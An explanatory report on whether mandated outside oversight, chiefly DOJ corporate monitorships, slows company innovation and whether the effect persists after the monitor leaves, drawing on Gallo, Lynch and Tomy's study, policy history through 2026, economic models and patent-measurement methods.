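# Does mandated outside safety oversight slow innovation, and does the effect last after the overseer leaves?

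## Corporate monitors and other mandated outside oversight

Mandated outside oversight means that a law, regulator, court or legal settlement requires a company to let outsiders check it. Drug regulators, factory inspectors and financial auditors do this work. So do corporate monitors, outsiders whom a company must hire and pay under a settlement with prosecutors. They check the company's compliance with the law and report to the government. Supporters expect outside overseers to prevent harm, while critics expect them to make companies slow and timid. People now have the same dispute about companies that build advanced AI.

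The most direct evidence on whether mandated outside oversight reduces innovation, and whether the loss lasts after the overseer leaves, comes from one study of United States companies. Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023), in *Out of Site, Out of Mind?*, compared companies that had a monitor with companies that had settled criminal cases without one. They found that the monitored companies produced fewer patents and that the shortfall continued after the monitors left. The estimates are imprecise because only 59 of the settlements in the sample required a monitor.

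### A monitorship from start to finish

A monitorship, the fixed period that a monitor spends at a company, starts with an investigation that neither the government nor the company wants to take to trial. Corporate prosecutions are slow and expensive for the government, as Khanna and Dickinson explained in *The Corporate Monitor* (2007), and a company may fear damage to its reputation more than the fine. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen chose to go to trial after the Enron scandal, and its clients left and the firm collapsed.

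Prosecutors and companies often sign a prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors agree not to pursue charges while the company meets set conditions. The company typically pays a penalty, admits to a statement of facts and promises reforms. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges in court and then suspend them. In a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charges and no judge supervises the agreement. Judges seldom reject deferred agreements, so this difference matters less than it sounds. If the company breaks the terms, prosecutors can use its admissions against it in court.

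Gallo and colleagues collected 193 of these agreements between the Justice Department and listed companies, signed from 2001 to 2019. The agreements lasted 30 months on average. Prosecutors required a monitor more often when the penalty was large or when the agreement also ordered changes to the board. They did so less often when the company had reported its own wrongdoing or had many independent directors.

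*Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025), issued by the head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, sets out the current procedure for choosing a monitor. The company proposes three to five candidates and says which one it prefers. Each candidate certifies that he or she has not worked for the company in the past two years and has no stake in it. The company promises not to hire the monitor for at least two years after the job ends. Prosecutors interview the candidates, ask for new names if they are dissatisfied, and send a recommendation to a standing committee of senior officials.

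Khanna and Dickinson examined 25 older agreements. In most of them, the company and the government chose the monitor together, but the two researchers thought the government in effect made the choice because it could threaten criminal charges. Most of the monitors whose careers they could trace were former judges, prosecutors or lawyers from the Securities and Exchange Commission. That background is more useful for investigating bribes or false accounts than for judging whether a new approval step will delay a laboratory's work.

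The monitor first gets to know the business, its staff and its board, then draws up a work plan. Much of the early argument is about that plan: which documents the company must hand over, whom the monitor may interview, and how far the monitor can impose changes. Agreements often leave these points vague. Nobody knows at the signing what the monitor will need to look at, and Khanna and Dickinson concluded from their interviews that the lawyers negotiate charges and fines first and the monitor last. The vagueness makes it more likely that the monitor's work will spread beyond the original problem, which practitioners call scope creep. At the telecommunications company WorldCom, the monitor began by guarding against looting and the destruction of documents and, with the consent of both sides, ended up overhauling internal controls and corporate governance.

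Monitors report periodically to the government and usually also to the audit committee of the company's board. The public rarely sees these reports, partly because companies worry about trade secrets. Seven of the 25 agreements gave the monitor broad powers, in some cases including the power to dismiss employees, while other monitors were closer to advisers. But a company that rejects even an adviser's recommendations risks having prosecutors withdraw the agreement and revive the case. None of the 25 agreements gave the company an explicit way to replace its monitor.

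The agreement also sets when the monitor leaves. Khanna and Dickinson found that terms normally ran from 12 to 36 months, with five years as the upper end, and that about half the agreements included an option to extend. In fifteen agreements, the company still had some obligations after the monitor left.

In June 2005 the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb (BMS) signed a deferred prosecution agreement over charges that it had conspired to commit securities fraud. The agreement allowed a monitor to "require BMS to take any steps he believes are necessary" to comply with its terms. He reported to the Justice Department every quarter, and senior managers could read a report only after the department had reviewed it. According to Gallo and colleagues, the monitor uncovered antitrust violations unrelated to the original charges. The company dismissed its chief executive, and it later pleaded guilty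 to making false statements to the government.

Khanna and Dickinson add that the general counsel also lost his post, in September 2006, and that both dismissals followed the monitor's recommendation. Some observers suspected that the company acted to stop the monitor from asking prosecutors to cancel the agreement. The case contains no evidence that the company's scientists did anything differently. Managers elsewhere could still conclude from it that an outsider who arrives to look at the accounts may find something else and end careers, and that could make executives wary of risky projects.

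### Licensing, inspection and audit

Most companies never have a corporate monitor. The outside checks they do face differ in who appoints the overseer, who pays, what the overseer can stop, and how long the oversight lasts.

| Type of oversight | Who appoints the overseer | Who pays | What the overseer can stop | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate monitor | The company proposes candidates; prosecutors approve one | The company | Depends on the agreement; a bad report can revive the prosecution | A fixed term, usually one to three years |
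| Licensing before sale (new medicines, for example) | The law names a regulator | Taxpayers, often with fees from applicants | The sale itself | Returns with each new product |
| Periodic inspection (factories, power plants) | A regulator sends its inspectors | Mostly taxpayers; fees in some industries | Operations at a dangerous site, where the law gives that power | As long as the site operates |
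| Compulsory audit (the accounts of listed companies) | The company chooses an approved auditor | The company | Nothing directly; the auditor can refuse to endorse the accounts | Every year, without an end date |

A monitor has less reason than an auditor to please the company. A company must have an audit, but it can usually change its auditor, so an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to be accommodating. The company also pays its monitor but cannot dismiss one at will. Gallo and colleagues describe a trade-off in which an outsider is harder for management to capture but knows less about the business. Monitors can partly make up for this lack of knowledge because they have wide authority to gather information inside the company.

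Corporate monitors developed from court-appointed overseers. A special master helps a judge carry out a ruling and normally has narrow duties, while a bankruptcy trustee more or less runs the company. Khanna and Dickinson place the monitor between the two, with more frequent contact than a special master and powers that in some agreements approach those of a trustee.

Each type of oversight can also slow a company in a different way. A licensing agency can keep a finished product off the market during its review, and an inspector can interrupt work at one site. A monitor seldom has any say over a particular product, so any effect on research must be indirect, through money, management time, new procedures or fear of what the monitor might find. The measured effect of monitors is therefore a poor guide to the effect of licensing, and vice versa.

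Researchers can observe what happens after a monitorship ends. They rarely get that chance with licensing and annual audits, which continue for as long as a company stays in the business. But monitored companies are an unusual group, because prosecutors assign monitors to firms that have already admitted to serious misconduct, whereas licensing rules apply to careful and careless firms alike.

### Justice Department policy from 2008 to 2026

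The Justice Department has changed its policy on monitors several times, and the content of monitorships has changed with it. The modern form dates from a 1994 settlement with the brokerage firm Prudential Securities, but monitors remained rare for another decade. In *Can Corporate Monitorships Improve Corporate Compliance?*, Ford and Hess counted at least 44 Justice Department monitorships by about 2008, almost all from 2003 or later. From interviews with monitors, regulators and consultants, they judged that monitorships were much less ambitious in practice than the government's statements suggested, and at risk of missing their goals.

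In 2008 Craig Morford, then acting deputy attorney general, wrote the guidance on corporate monitors that later memos build on. He told prosecutors to weigh a monitor's benefits to the company and the public against its cost and its effect on the company's operations. He also required each part of the Justice Department to form a committee to vet candidates. He was less clear about which cases called for a monitor. Two memos in 2009 and 2010 added a procedure for disputes between monitors and companies, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025).

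Companies kept complaining about cost and scope. In 2018 Brian Benczkowski, then head of the Criminal Division, wrote that a monitor "will not be necessary in many corporate criminal resolutions" and that prosecutors should fit the monitor's task to the problem at hand. The Biden administration dropped the suggestion that monitors were an exception, and in 2021 and 2022 Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco told prosecutors to apply no presumption for or against them. *Revised Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Polite, 2023) lists ten factors for prosecutors to weigh, including whether the company had reported itself and whether it had tested its new controls. The memorandum also lengthened the ban on a company hiring its former monitor from two years to three.

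The friendlier language did not lead to more monitors. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Monitorships* list, which covers the Criminal Division's main unit for corporate cases, the Fraud Section, shows appointments in 2022 at the commodities group Glencore, NatWest Markets, Stericycle and Balfour Beatty Communities, then none until the shipbuilder Austal USA in 2025. The decline therefore began well before the 2025 policy.

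That policy came in two memos on 12 May 2025. Galeotti (2025), in *Focus, Fairness, and Efficiency in the Fight Against White-Collar Crime*, warned prosecutors against overreach that "punishes risk-taking and hinders innovation", though he cited no research for the claim. He told them to impose a monitor only when they could not expect a company without a monitor to build an effective compliance program or prevent a repeat of the offense. He also announced a review of every existing monitorship.

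Under the companion memo, each agreement must now cap the monitor's hourly rates. The monitor must submit a budget for the whole engagement and a new estimate before each phase, and cannot start the phase until the Criminal Division approves the estimate. The monitor should address only the risk that the original crime will recur. The company, the monitor and the government must meet together at least twice a year, which Galeotti presented as a guard against monitors who go too far. Prosecutors should not impose a monitor where a company's ordinary regulator can provide enough oversight.

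These are large changes. Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises companies on such cases, noted that some people had called the earlier arrangement a "blank check" because companies hesitated to complain about a monitor's bills and the government hesitated to interfere. The agreements that Gallo and colleagues studied all date from before 2020, so their estimates apply to monitors on the older, looser terms. A monitor with a fixed budget and a narrow task might well cost a company less.

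Galeotti reported in the May memo that the review had already led the Criminal Division to end several agreements early, but he did not name the companies. Nearly six months later, some monitorships had ended ahead of schedule and others remained, according to Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ's monitorship policy six months in*. Glencore is the clearest named case. Law360 Pulse's *Compliance Group Of The Year*, a profile of the law firm WilmerHale, credited the firm with obtaining an early end to Glencore's monitorship and helping NatWest Markets end its own, though it is less clear whether NatWest's also ended early. Another law firm, Sidley Austin, persuaded the department to drop a monitor requirement from a settlement involving the Navy and Coast Guard, according to a companion profile in Law360 Pulse. The Fraud Section's annual count for 2025, summarized in JD Supra's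 *Takeaways From DOJ Fraud Section's 2025 Year in Review*, listed 39 companies under active settlements, of which six had monitors and 33 reported on themselves.

Policy continued in the same direction in 2026. On 10 March the department issued its first corporate enforcement policy covering all its divisions. Chemerinsky and McCarthy (2026), in *How DOJ Is Approaching Monitorship After Signaling Limits*, read it as a sign that prosecutors should use monitors only in limited circumstances. Prosecutors have also kept shortening agreements. In August they asked a judge to release Freepoint Commodities, a Connecticut trading firm, from its deferred prosecution agreement nearly four months early (Steele, 2026, *Feds Seek Early End To Commodities Firm Bribery Case DPA*). By late October the advocacy group Public Citizen had counted 205 corporate enforcement cases that the Trump administration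 had dropped or reversed (Jaeger, 2026, *Trump administration has dropped or reversed 205 corporate enforcement cases*). That total includes investigations and lawsuits as well as earlier settlements, so it doesn't measure how many monitors left early.

In December the Justice Department published guidance on how it will judge compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use advanced AI (Compliance Week, *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect*, 2026). Prosecutors give heavy weight to the quality of a compliance program when deciding whether to impose a monitor, so the guidance could affect whether an AI developer that settles a criminal case gets one.

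### How researchers isolate the effect of a monitor

The policy swings are useful for research because, if the decision to impose a monitor depends partly on which administration is in office, two companies with similar offenses may be treated differently for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Gallo and colleagues use this point to argue that companies without a monitor are a fair comparison group.

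Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group. Suppose, with invented figures, that monitored firms averaged 100 patents a year before their agreements and 80 afterwards. A fall of 20 looks like the monitor's doing. But suppose that the comparison firms, which signed agreements without a monitor, went from 100 to 90 over the same years. Something other than monitors, perhaps a recession or the strain of the prosecution, cost those firms 10 patents, and it presumably cost the monitored firms about as much. The estimated effect of the monitor is what remains:

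(80 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −10

The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without monitors, an assumption called parallel trends. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers check whether the groups followed similar trends in the years before the agreements. Similar trends make the assumption more believable but don't prove it.

Monitored and comparison firms in the sample were similar in size, debt and profitability, but their agreements differed. Prosecutors ordered board changes in 78 percent of the agreements with a monitor and 40 percent of those without, and a new or better compliance program in 97 percent and 75 percent, respectively. A new board might cut back on research without any prompting from a monitor. To account for such differences in their main analysis, which concerns violations of the law, Gallo and colleagues matched firms on the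 terms of their agreements and on other traits, but matching can't adjust for differences that weren't recorded.

Every company in the sample, including the comparison firms, had been investigated and had signed an agreement. The estimate therefore measures the effect of adding a monitor to the investigation, the penalty and the other reforms. It excludes any harm that those did to research in both groups.

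Chance can also make two groups of companies change by different amounts, because patent counts vary from year to year. Researchers call a difference statistically significant when chance would rarely produce one at least that large if the monitor had no effect. "Rarely" usually means less than 5 percent of the time, though some economists also report results at 10 percent. A result that misses the cut-off is not evidence of no effect. With few companies, the estimate may be imprecise, meaning that the figures might be consistent with a serious loss, no loss or even a small gain. Statistical significance also does not measure importance, since even a trivial difference will be significant in a very large sample.

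How long a drop in innovation lasts matters as much as its size. Innovation may fall while the overseer is present, when managers are answering questions and rewriting procedures. If it then recovers, the loss to society is mostly a delay. To find out whether innovation stays lower after the overseer leaves, researchers must compare the years after exit with the years before the overseer arrived. Comparing them only with the monitored years would show just whether innovation had improved since the monitorship. Even with the right comparison, a low patent count soon after exit may reflect projects that the company cancelled during the monitorship, because patents come later than the research behind them.

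The benefits of oversight may also fade after the overseer leaves. For corporate monitors, the benefit is fewer violations of the law; for a drug regulator or a nuclear inspector, it is fewer injuries and accidents. Gallo and colleagues found that violations fell while monitors were on site and returned to their old level after the monitors left, while innovation stayed down. Oversight could be worthwhile if it did nearly the opposite, reducing innovation somewhat for two years but leaving a company permanently safer.

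## How outside oversight can slow research or help it

Corporate monitors seldom have a say over products, so any harm they do to research is usually indirect, and how long it lasts depends partly on how it happens. Oversight stops taking up money and managers' time when the monitor leaves, but cautious habits may remain. Oversight can also improve research, sometimes in ways that lower patent counts.

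### The monitor's bill

Companies usually keep the cost of a monitor private. Gallo and colleagues pieced together an estimate from press reports, legal websites and conversations with lawyers in the field. They put a monitor's rate at $1,500 to $2,000 an hour. Full-time work comes to about 173 hours a month, and the average monitorship in their sample lasted 31 months:

$1,500 × 173 × 31 = $8,044,500

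$2,000 × 173 × 31 = $10,726,000

The company also pays for the monitor's team, which costs more than the monitor does. Gallo and colleagues estimate that a monitorship costs $30 million to $50 million on average, including lawyers, forensic accountants and compliance consultants. One reportedly cost $130 million. The median penalty across all the agreements they studied was $17 million, so some companies may have paid more for the monitorship than in penalties. However, monitored firms tended to pay larger penalties.

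These figures are rough because a monitor who also runs a law practice would bill fewer hours than a full-time one, and the press is more likely to report an unusually large bill than an ordinary one. Gallo and colleagues add that a monitorship costs about 2 percent of the average net income of the companies in their sample. If they compared the whole bill with one year's profit, that is less than 1 percent of profit a year over 31 months. The same bill would be a heavier burden for the smaller companies, which an average doesn't show.

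Paying for a monitorship reduces research only if a company lacks savings and easy credit, or if its managers have to find the money within a fixed budget. If a company that spends $1 billion a year on research took the entire cost of a $50 million monitorship out of that budget, its research spending would fall by only about 2 percent a year.

If monitors' fees were the main problem, research would fall most at companies with little cash, other spending would fall too, and both would recover when the fees stopped. Gallo and colleagues found that monitored firms were no more likely than comparison firms to record restructuring charges, which cover the costs of closing sites or laying off staff. This test could miss small cuts, since a company can shelve a project or leave a post unfilled without recording a charge. Still, fees alone are unlikely to explain a large and lasting loss of research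 at companies of this size. The limits on monitors' rates and budgets that the Justice Department introduced in 2025 could therefore save companies money without helping research much.

### Managers' time

Executives have to find documents, sit for interviews and respond to the monitor's recommendations. Monitors in the sample had to submit an average of nearly four reports to the government. Many agreements also created work that continued between reports. Of all the agreements, with or without a monitor, 46 percent gave senior managers new oversight duties and 58 percent gave the board new monitoring duties.

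Outside oversight can slow research by taking up time that executives would otherwise spend making decisions. If only the head of research can approve new projects, a week of interviews with the overseer may hold up several teams. The number of new projects would fall first, and the number of patents only later. The effect should be largest where the same few people run both compliance and research, and small where a laboratory has its own management.

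Managers at a monitored firm may also neglect research because compliance is easier to check. Ignoring a monitor's recommendation might revive a criminal case, but nobody outside the company will notice an idea that no one had time to pursue. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in a 1991 model that when people have several tasks, paying more for one draws attention away from the others. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, describes this result as close to his own explanation of why ordinary performance pay can discourage innovation.

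This loss should shrink soon after the monitor leaves, unless the company keeps the new committees and approval steps. Gallo and colleagues did not measure executives' hours, so they could not test this directly.

### Delay

A new approval step can make a project late without making it any worse. The cost of waiting depends on the project's value, the length of the delay and the discount rate, which is the yearly rate at which a payment loses value because it comes later:

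loss = V(1 − e^(−rT))

Here V is the project's value today if it finishes on schedule, r is the discount rate, T is the delay in years and e is a constant, about 2.718. For a project worth 100 and a discount rate of 10 percent, the loss is about 4.9 for a half-year delay, 9.5 for a one-year delay and 18.1 for a two-year delay.

Even a short delay can stop a project that is barely worth doing. Suppose the company must spend 97 at the start to obtain the project worth 100. If the project stays on schedule, the company gains 3. If the company expects a half-year delay after spending the money, the project is worth only 95.1, and the company would lose 1.9 by starting. It will cancel the project, and society will lose the whole invention.

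The loss is also greater if a rival might get there first. In the simplest case, a rival who wins takes the entire market, and the chance of this happening is constant over time at a yearly rate h. The formula becomes:

loss = V(1 − e^(−(r + h)T))

With h at 0.4, a rival has about an 18 percent chance of winning during a half-year delay, and the expected loss rises from 4.9 to about 22.1. The company, not society, bears most of this additional loss, because the public still gets the invention from the rival. The distinction matters for AI developers because several are racing to build similar systems.

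Delay alone should make patent filings dip and then recover. Suppose a company files 100 patents a year until a new review makes every project half a year late. It files 50 in the first year and then goes back to 100. If filings stay low for years after the monitor leaves, the company must have cancelled projects, started fewer or kept the slow procedures. A review that takes place while the research continues may cause no delay.

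### Caution

Managers may propose fewer new projects because they expect someone to overrule them. Burkart, Gromb and Panunzi (1997), in *Large shareholders, monitoring, and the value of the firm*, showed that this can happen even when the overseer always makes the right decision. In their theory, the overseer is a large shareholder, and the manager has to make an effort to find new projects. Edmans (2013), in *Blockholders and Corporate Governance*, explains that the manager prefers the project that benefits him most, perhaps because it brings prestige, but a shareholder who monitors closely can insist on the one that is best for the company. This is useful once the manager has found some projects, but a manager who expects to be overruled has less reason to look for any.

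Some invented figures illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a manager has a 60 percent chance of finding a project if nobody will overrule him, and this chance falls in proportion to the risk that the shareholder will overrule him. The project earns 100 if the shareholder decides how to run it and 20 if the manager does.

| Chance that the shareholder overrules the manager | Chance that the manager finds a project | Expected earnings |
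|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 12.0 |
| 40% | 36% | 18.7 |
| 80% | 12% | 10.1 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.0 |

Moderate oversight is best here because without oversight the manager wastes most of what he finds, and with too much he stops searching. The best amount would be lower if the manager's own choices were better. If his version earned 80 instead of 20, any oversight would reduce expected earnings.

A corporate monitor doesn't choose a company's projects, so the theory applies only loosely. Burkart and Panunzi (2006) describe a somewhat closer case in *Agency Conflicts, Ownership Concentration, and Legal Shareholder Protection*. They argue that monitoring discourages initiative because it limits what managers can take for themselves, and that laws protecting shareholders can do the same. A monitor who enforces the law might have a similar effect. The argument is weaker where managers have other reasons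 to look for new projects, such as pay that depends on successful products.

New methods often fail at first, which Manso gives as another reason for caution. In his model, a manager works for two periods, and in each he can use a familiar method with a known chance of success, try a new method with an unknown chance, or make no effort. The new method initially looks worse than the familiar one, but looks better if it succeeds once. The sensible way to explore is therefore to try the new method, keep it if it works, and go back to the familiar one if it doesn't.

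Suppose that the familiar method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 40 percent chance at first, which rises to 80 percent after a success. Using the familiar method twice produces one success on average. Exploring produces slightly more:

0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02

Now suppose the manager earns a bonus for each success and the company dismisses him if he fails in the first period. He can expect 0.75 bonuses from the familiar method and only 0.72 from the new one, so he chooses the familiar method, even though the new one is still better for the company.

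Manso concludes that a company that wants innovation should tolerate or even reward early failure, and pay for later success. It should also offer job security, long-term commitments and quick feedback. His conclusion about dismissal is less clear-cut than the example suggests, because the threat of dismissal also keeps a manager from slacking. When a manager is tempted mainly to slack, the threat can make it cheaper to encourage exploration.

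Experiments give the theory some support. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso paid one group of laboratory subjects a fixed wage and another a share of all their profits. A third group received a share of their profits from only the second half of the experiment, so early failures did not reduce their pay. The third group explored more and was more likely to find a new business strategy. Manso also cites studies of real companies, including evidence that laws restricting dismissal encourage innovation and that venture capitalists who tolerate failure back more innovative companies.

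But monitors look for lawbreaking, and it isn't illegal for an honest experiment to fail. A monitor makes researchers cautious only if managers fear that a failure will attract attention, or that an inquiry into it will uncover something else. Such fear seems more likely at a drug company, where a failed trial may raise questions about what the company told investors, than at a company monitored for paying bribes to win construction contracts.

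Caution is hard to observe because the threat of intervention can change behavior even when no one intervenes. Edmans raises this problem for research on large shareholders, and it applies equally to monitors. Managers may avoid unusual projects even if the monitor never mentions research. Researchers studying this effect would have to look for a change in the kind of work firms do, such as fewer patents in unfamiliar fields. The change could last after the monitor leaves if managers who learned to avoid risk are still choosing the projects.

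### Leaked secrets and new violations

A monitor with wide access may see information that competitors would want. Monitors' reports usually stay private, but managers who fear leaks might postpone sensitive research until the monitor leaves, or keep it out of written records. They might also apply for patents sooner, since a patent protects an invention even if the details leak. Fear of leaks could therefore lower or raise the number of patents, and a rise would not mean the company had become more inventive.

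This fear should be weak when the monitor's work has little to do with research. Of the 59 monitorships in the sample, 27 were foreign bribery cases. A monitor in one of these cases has more reason to read payment records and contracts with sales agents than laboratory notebooks.

Managers have better grounds to fear that a monitor will find another offense, as the monitor at Bristol-Myers Squibb did. Gallo and colleagues also cite Standard Chartered, a bank that New York's financial regulator fined $300 million in 2014 after a monitor's discoveries. A company may respond by dropping activities whose legality is uncertain. Health care companies, which made up 22 percent of the monitored firms, do much of their research under detailed rules, so the activities they drop could include research.

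Only some of that lost research would have benefited society. Some of the projects may have been valuable and lawful, while others may have been exactly what the law was supposed to prevent. A patent count includes both. A monitor who investigates only the original offense should cause less of this fear but may miss more violations.

### How oversight can help

An overseer can help a company stop bad projects early. In the example based on Manso's model, exploring was worthwhile because the manager gave up the new method after a failure. If he had continued with it, his expected number of successes would have been 0.80 instead of 1.02, since the new method's chance of success drops to about 13 percent after a failure. People who have staked their reputations on a project may not want to admit that it has failed, but an outsider who insists on seeing the results can force them to decide whether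 to stop.

An overseer must understand research results to judge which projects to stop. Monitors, who are mostly lawyers, may be good at noticing that someone has hidden a bad result but poor at judging whether a disappointing one is worth pursuing. If an overseer does stop weak projects, the company will probably file fewer patents but lose little of value.

Oversight can also create demand for new products. A hospital that can't tell a reliable device from an unreliable one will pay only for average reliability, and that price may not cover the cost of developing something better. If the hospital trusts an outside inspector, the developer of a more reliable device can charge more and so has a reason to invest. The effect should be strongest for complex products whose faults take years to appear. It should be absent if buyers never learn what the inspector found, which is usually the case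 with corporate monitors.

Gallo and colleagues found one possible benefit for products. Executives at monitored firms used more language associated with quality in the question-and-answer part of earnings calls, and the change lasted after the monitorship ended. But this measures how executives talk, so a company could score higher without selling a better product.

Clear rules help when companies hold back because they don't know what the law allows. Suppose a product costs 50 to develop and will bring in 80, but there is a 40 percent chance that a regulator will later ban it. Expected revenue is only 48, so the company doesn't develop it. If the regulator could announce its decision in advance, the company would go ahead 60 percent of the time and make a profit of 30 each time. A monitor can't easily give this kind of assurance, because its approval does not bind the regulator.

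Regulation might also prompt inventions that companies would otherwise have missed. This idea is called the Porter hypothesis, after the business economist Michael Porter, who argued in 1991 that strict but well-designed environmental rules could lead companies to innovations that offset the cost of complying. A factory forced to reduce its waste, for example, may find that it was throwing away expensive materials. The modest version of the hypothesis is only that regulation causes some innovation, while the ambitious version is that companies end up better off than they were without the rule.

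One objection to the ambitious version is that a profit-seeking company should have found the savings by itself. Two replies are that managers don't have time to look everywhere and that they avoid risks that would benefit shareholders, as in Manso's model. Even so, engineers who work on meeting a new rule may have to abandon other projects, so an increase in environmental patents doesn't prove that total innovation has risen.

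The effect on innovation also depends on how the rule is designed. A limit on emissions leaves companies free to invent a cheaper way of meeting it, whereas an order to install a particular filter does not. Corporate monitors mostly deal with training, approvals and financial controls. They may lead a company to develop better software for tracking payments, but Porter had new production methods in mind.

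### Evidence from boards and large shareholders

Studies of company boards partly test whether closer monitoring makes managers cautious. In *The costs of intense board monitoring*, Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2011) compared companies by how much monitoring their independent directors did. They classed a board as an intense monitor if most of its independent directors sat on at least two of the three main monitoring committees (audit, pay and nominations).

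These boards were better at controlling managers. They tied the chief executive's job more closely to company performance and paid less excess compensation, and their companies manipulated earnings less. But they gave weaker strategic advice, and their managers were more short-sighted. Journal of Accountancy's *Highlights of Corporate Governance Research* (2011) adds that the study covered more than 2,000 companies and that those with intense monitoring invested less in research and development. These companies also took longer to complete acquisitions, and their share prices did about 0.5 percent worse when they announced one. Faleye and colleagues concluded from company values that the harm outweighed the benefit, especially where innovation was important or the business was complex.

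Part of this harm can't occur under a corporate monitor. Directors are supposed to advise managers as well as check them, so more time on checking leaves less for advice, whereas a monitor doesn't serve as the chief executive's strategic adviser. The short-sightedness could occur under a monitor too, because managers could react to any close scrutiny by favoring projects with quick and predictable results. Companies with little need for research may also be more likely to choose boards that concentrate on monitoring, in which case some of the difference in research spending would have existed anyway.

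Balsmeier, Fleming and Manso (2017) found in *Independent boards and innovation* that companies obtained more patents after moving to boards with a majority of independent directors, though the additional patents were mostly in fields the companies already knew. An independent board does not necessarily monitor intensely, so the two studies don't measure quite the same thing. Despite their apparent conflict, both findings could also be right, because a company that drops the projects least likely to succeed and improves existing products might spend less on research and file more patents.

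Differences in the amount of monitoring may explain some of the disagreement. *Too much of a good thing* (2016), a paper on boards and research investment, argues that research spending first rises and then falls as monitoring increases, and that the turning point depends on the skills and experience of the people involved. The theory of Burkart and colleagues has a similar trade-off, in which moderate oversight does better than too little or too much.

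Large shareholders provide stronger evidence that monitoring can help. Sapra, Subramanian and Subramanian (2008), in *Corporate Governance and Innovation*, found that each additional large shareholder or public pension fund was associated with 17 percent more patents a year, 20 percent more citations to those patents and 3 percent higher research spending relative to sales. Because large investors might simply prefer companies they expect to innovate, Sapra and colleagues also used companies' entry into and exit from the S&P 500 share index, which changes who owns their shares for reasons partly separate from their research plans. The results held, although joining a major index might affect a company in other ways.

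Sapra and colleagues reverse the argument of Burkart and colleagues. Both theories involve the personal benefits that managers get from running a company. Burkart and colleagues argue that managers look for new projects because of these benefits, so monitoring that reduces the benefits also reduces the search. Sapra and colleagues argue that the benefits make managers cautious, because an innovative project makes a takeover more likely, and a manager who loses control in a takeover loses the benefits too. Monitoring reduces what managers have to lose, which makes them more willing to innovate. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether managers at a given company worry more about interference or a takeover.

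Corporate monitors have different incentives from boards and large shareholders. A large shareholder who encourages a risky project makes money if it succeeds, and directors share some of the credit. A monitor gains nothing from a successful invention but may be blamed for a violation he or she missed. Monitors therefore have more reason to favor caution than the overseers in these studies, so the increase in patents that Sapra and colleagues found may not be a reliable guide to what a monitor would do.

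## How a change in innovation is measured

Studies of boards and large shareholders measure innovation by patents, citations or research spending. A company can rise on one of these measures while falling on another, so whether oversight seems to harm innovation can depend on which one the researcher picks. None of them measures invention directly. Companies choose which inventions to patent, and research spending may not produce any.

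### Patent counts

Researchers usually date a patent by the year the company applied for it, because that is closer to the invention than the year it was granted. Brav, Jiang and colleagues, in *How does hedge fund activism reshape corporate innovation?*, put the average wait between application and grant at about two years. If researchers used the grant year instead, a drop in research during a monitorship might not appear in the data until the monitor had left.

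Dating patents by application year makes the counts for recent years too low, because most patent databases contain only applications that the patent office has granted. Suppose a company makes 100 successful applications every year, and the office takes two years to grant half of them and three years to grant the rest. A researcher whose data end in 2019 will count 100 patents for 2016, 50 for 2017 and none for 2018 or 2019, although the company was equally inventive throughout.

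A comparison group solves this problem only if the undercount is the same in both groups. If monitored firms work in fields where examiners are slower, a larger share of their recent patents will be missing, and their patenting will seem to decline in the years after the monitor leaves. Researchers can scale up recent counts to allow for the usual wait, but Lerner and Seru (2022) warn in *The Use and Misuse of Patent Data* that errors can remain after the common corrections and that these errors are related to company characteristics.

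Counting every application, granted or not, would avoid the wait for patents to be granted, but most unsuccessful US applications were kept secret until a change in the law took effect in November 2000. Even after that, applicants could opt out of publication, as *The USPTO Patent Examination Research Dataset* explains, so the published applications may not be typical of all applications.

Many inventions never become patents. A company may keep a manufacturing process secret if rivals can't work it out from the product. Other companies patent minor inventions to protect themselves in lawsuits. In *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (2017), Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues studied 15,787 listed US companies over six decades, leaving out industries that never patent, and found that only 5,801 had filed a patent. Drug, car and chemical companies were among the most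 innovative by their measures, and food, tobacco and clothing companies were among the least.

Difference-in-differences removes much of this variation because it compares each company with its own past. A constant habit therefore doesn't bias the estimate, but a change in habit, such as greater secrecy after a monitor arrives, looks like a change in inventiveness.

### Citations

A patent count gives a trivial invention the same weight as a major one. Researchers therefore also count how often later patents cite each patent, since important inventions should influence more later work. Citations are very unevenly distributed. In the data of Kogan and colleagues, the median patent received five citations, about 16 percent received none, and the top 1 percent received at least 90.

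Older patents have had more time to collect citations, and the number of citations a typical patent makes has changed over the years, so *The NBER Patent Citations Data File* advises against using raw counts. A common correction is to divide a patent's citations by the average for patents of the same year. A patent with 6 citations from a year when the average was 2 scores the same as one with 30 from a year when the average was 10. The correction works poorly for very recent patents, since one extra citation can change the score a lot.

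Citations can also show what kind of research a company is doing. Brav and colleagues call a patent exploratory if at least 80 percent of the patents it cites are new to the company, meaning that the company neither owned nor cited them in the previous five years. If the share of a company's patents that are exploratory falls, the company may have become more cautious, even if it files as many patents as before.

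A much-cited patent may still be worthless to its owner. In 2001 IBM obtained a patent on a system for reserving a place in the queue for an airplane toilet. The patent received 21 citations, which put it in the top fifth of patents granted that year, but IBM later let it lapse by not paying the renewal fee.

### Patent value

Patent value is an estimate of what a patent is worth to its owner, and Kogan and colleagues derive it from share prices. In November 2001, the patent office granted Amazon a patent on using electronic shopping carts to generate recommendations, and the company's shares rose by 34 percent in two days. Few cases are this clear, so the method has to separate a patent's effect from everything else that moves a share price.

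The US patent office grants patents on Tuesdays. Kogan and colleagues take the company's stock return from Tuesday to Thursday and subtract the return of the whole market. They chose this window because trading in a company's shares picks up for about two days after a grant.

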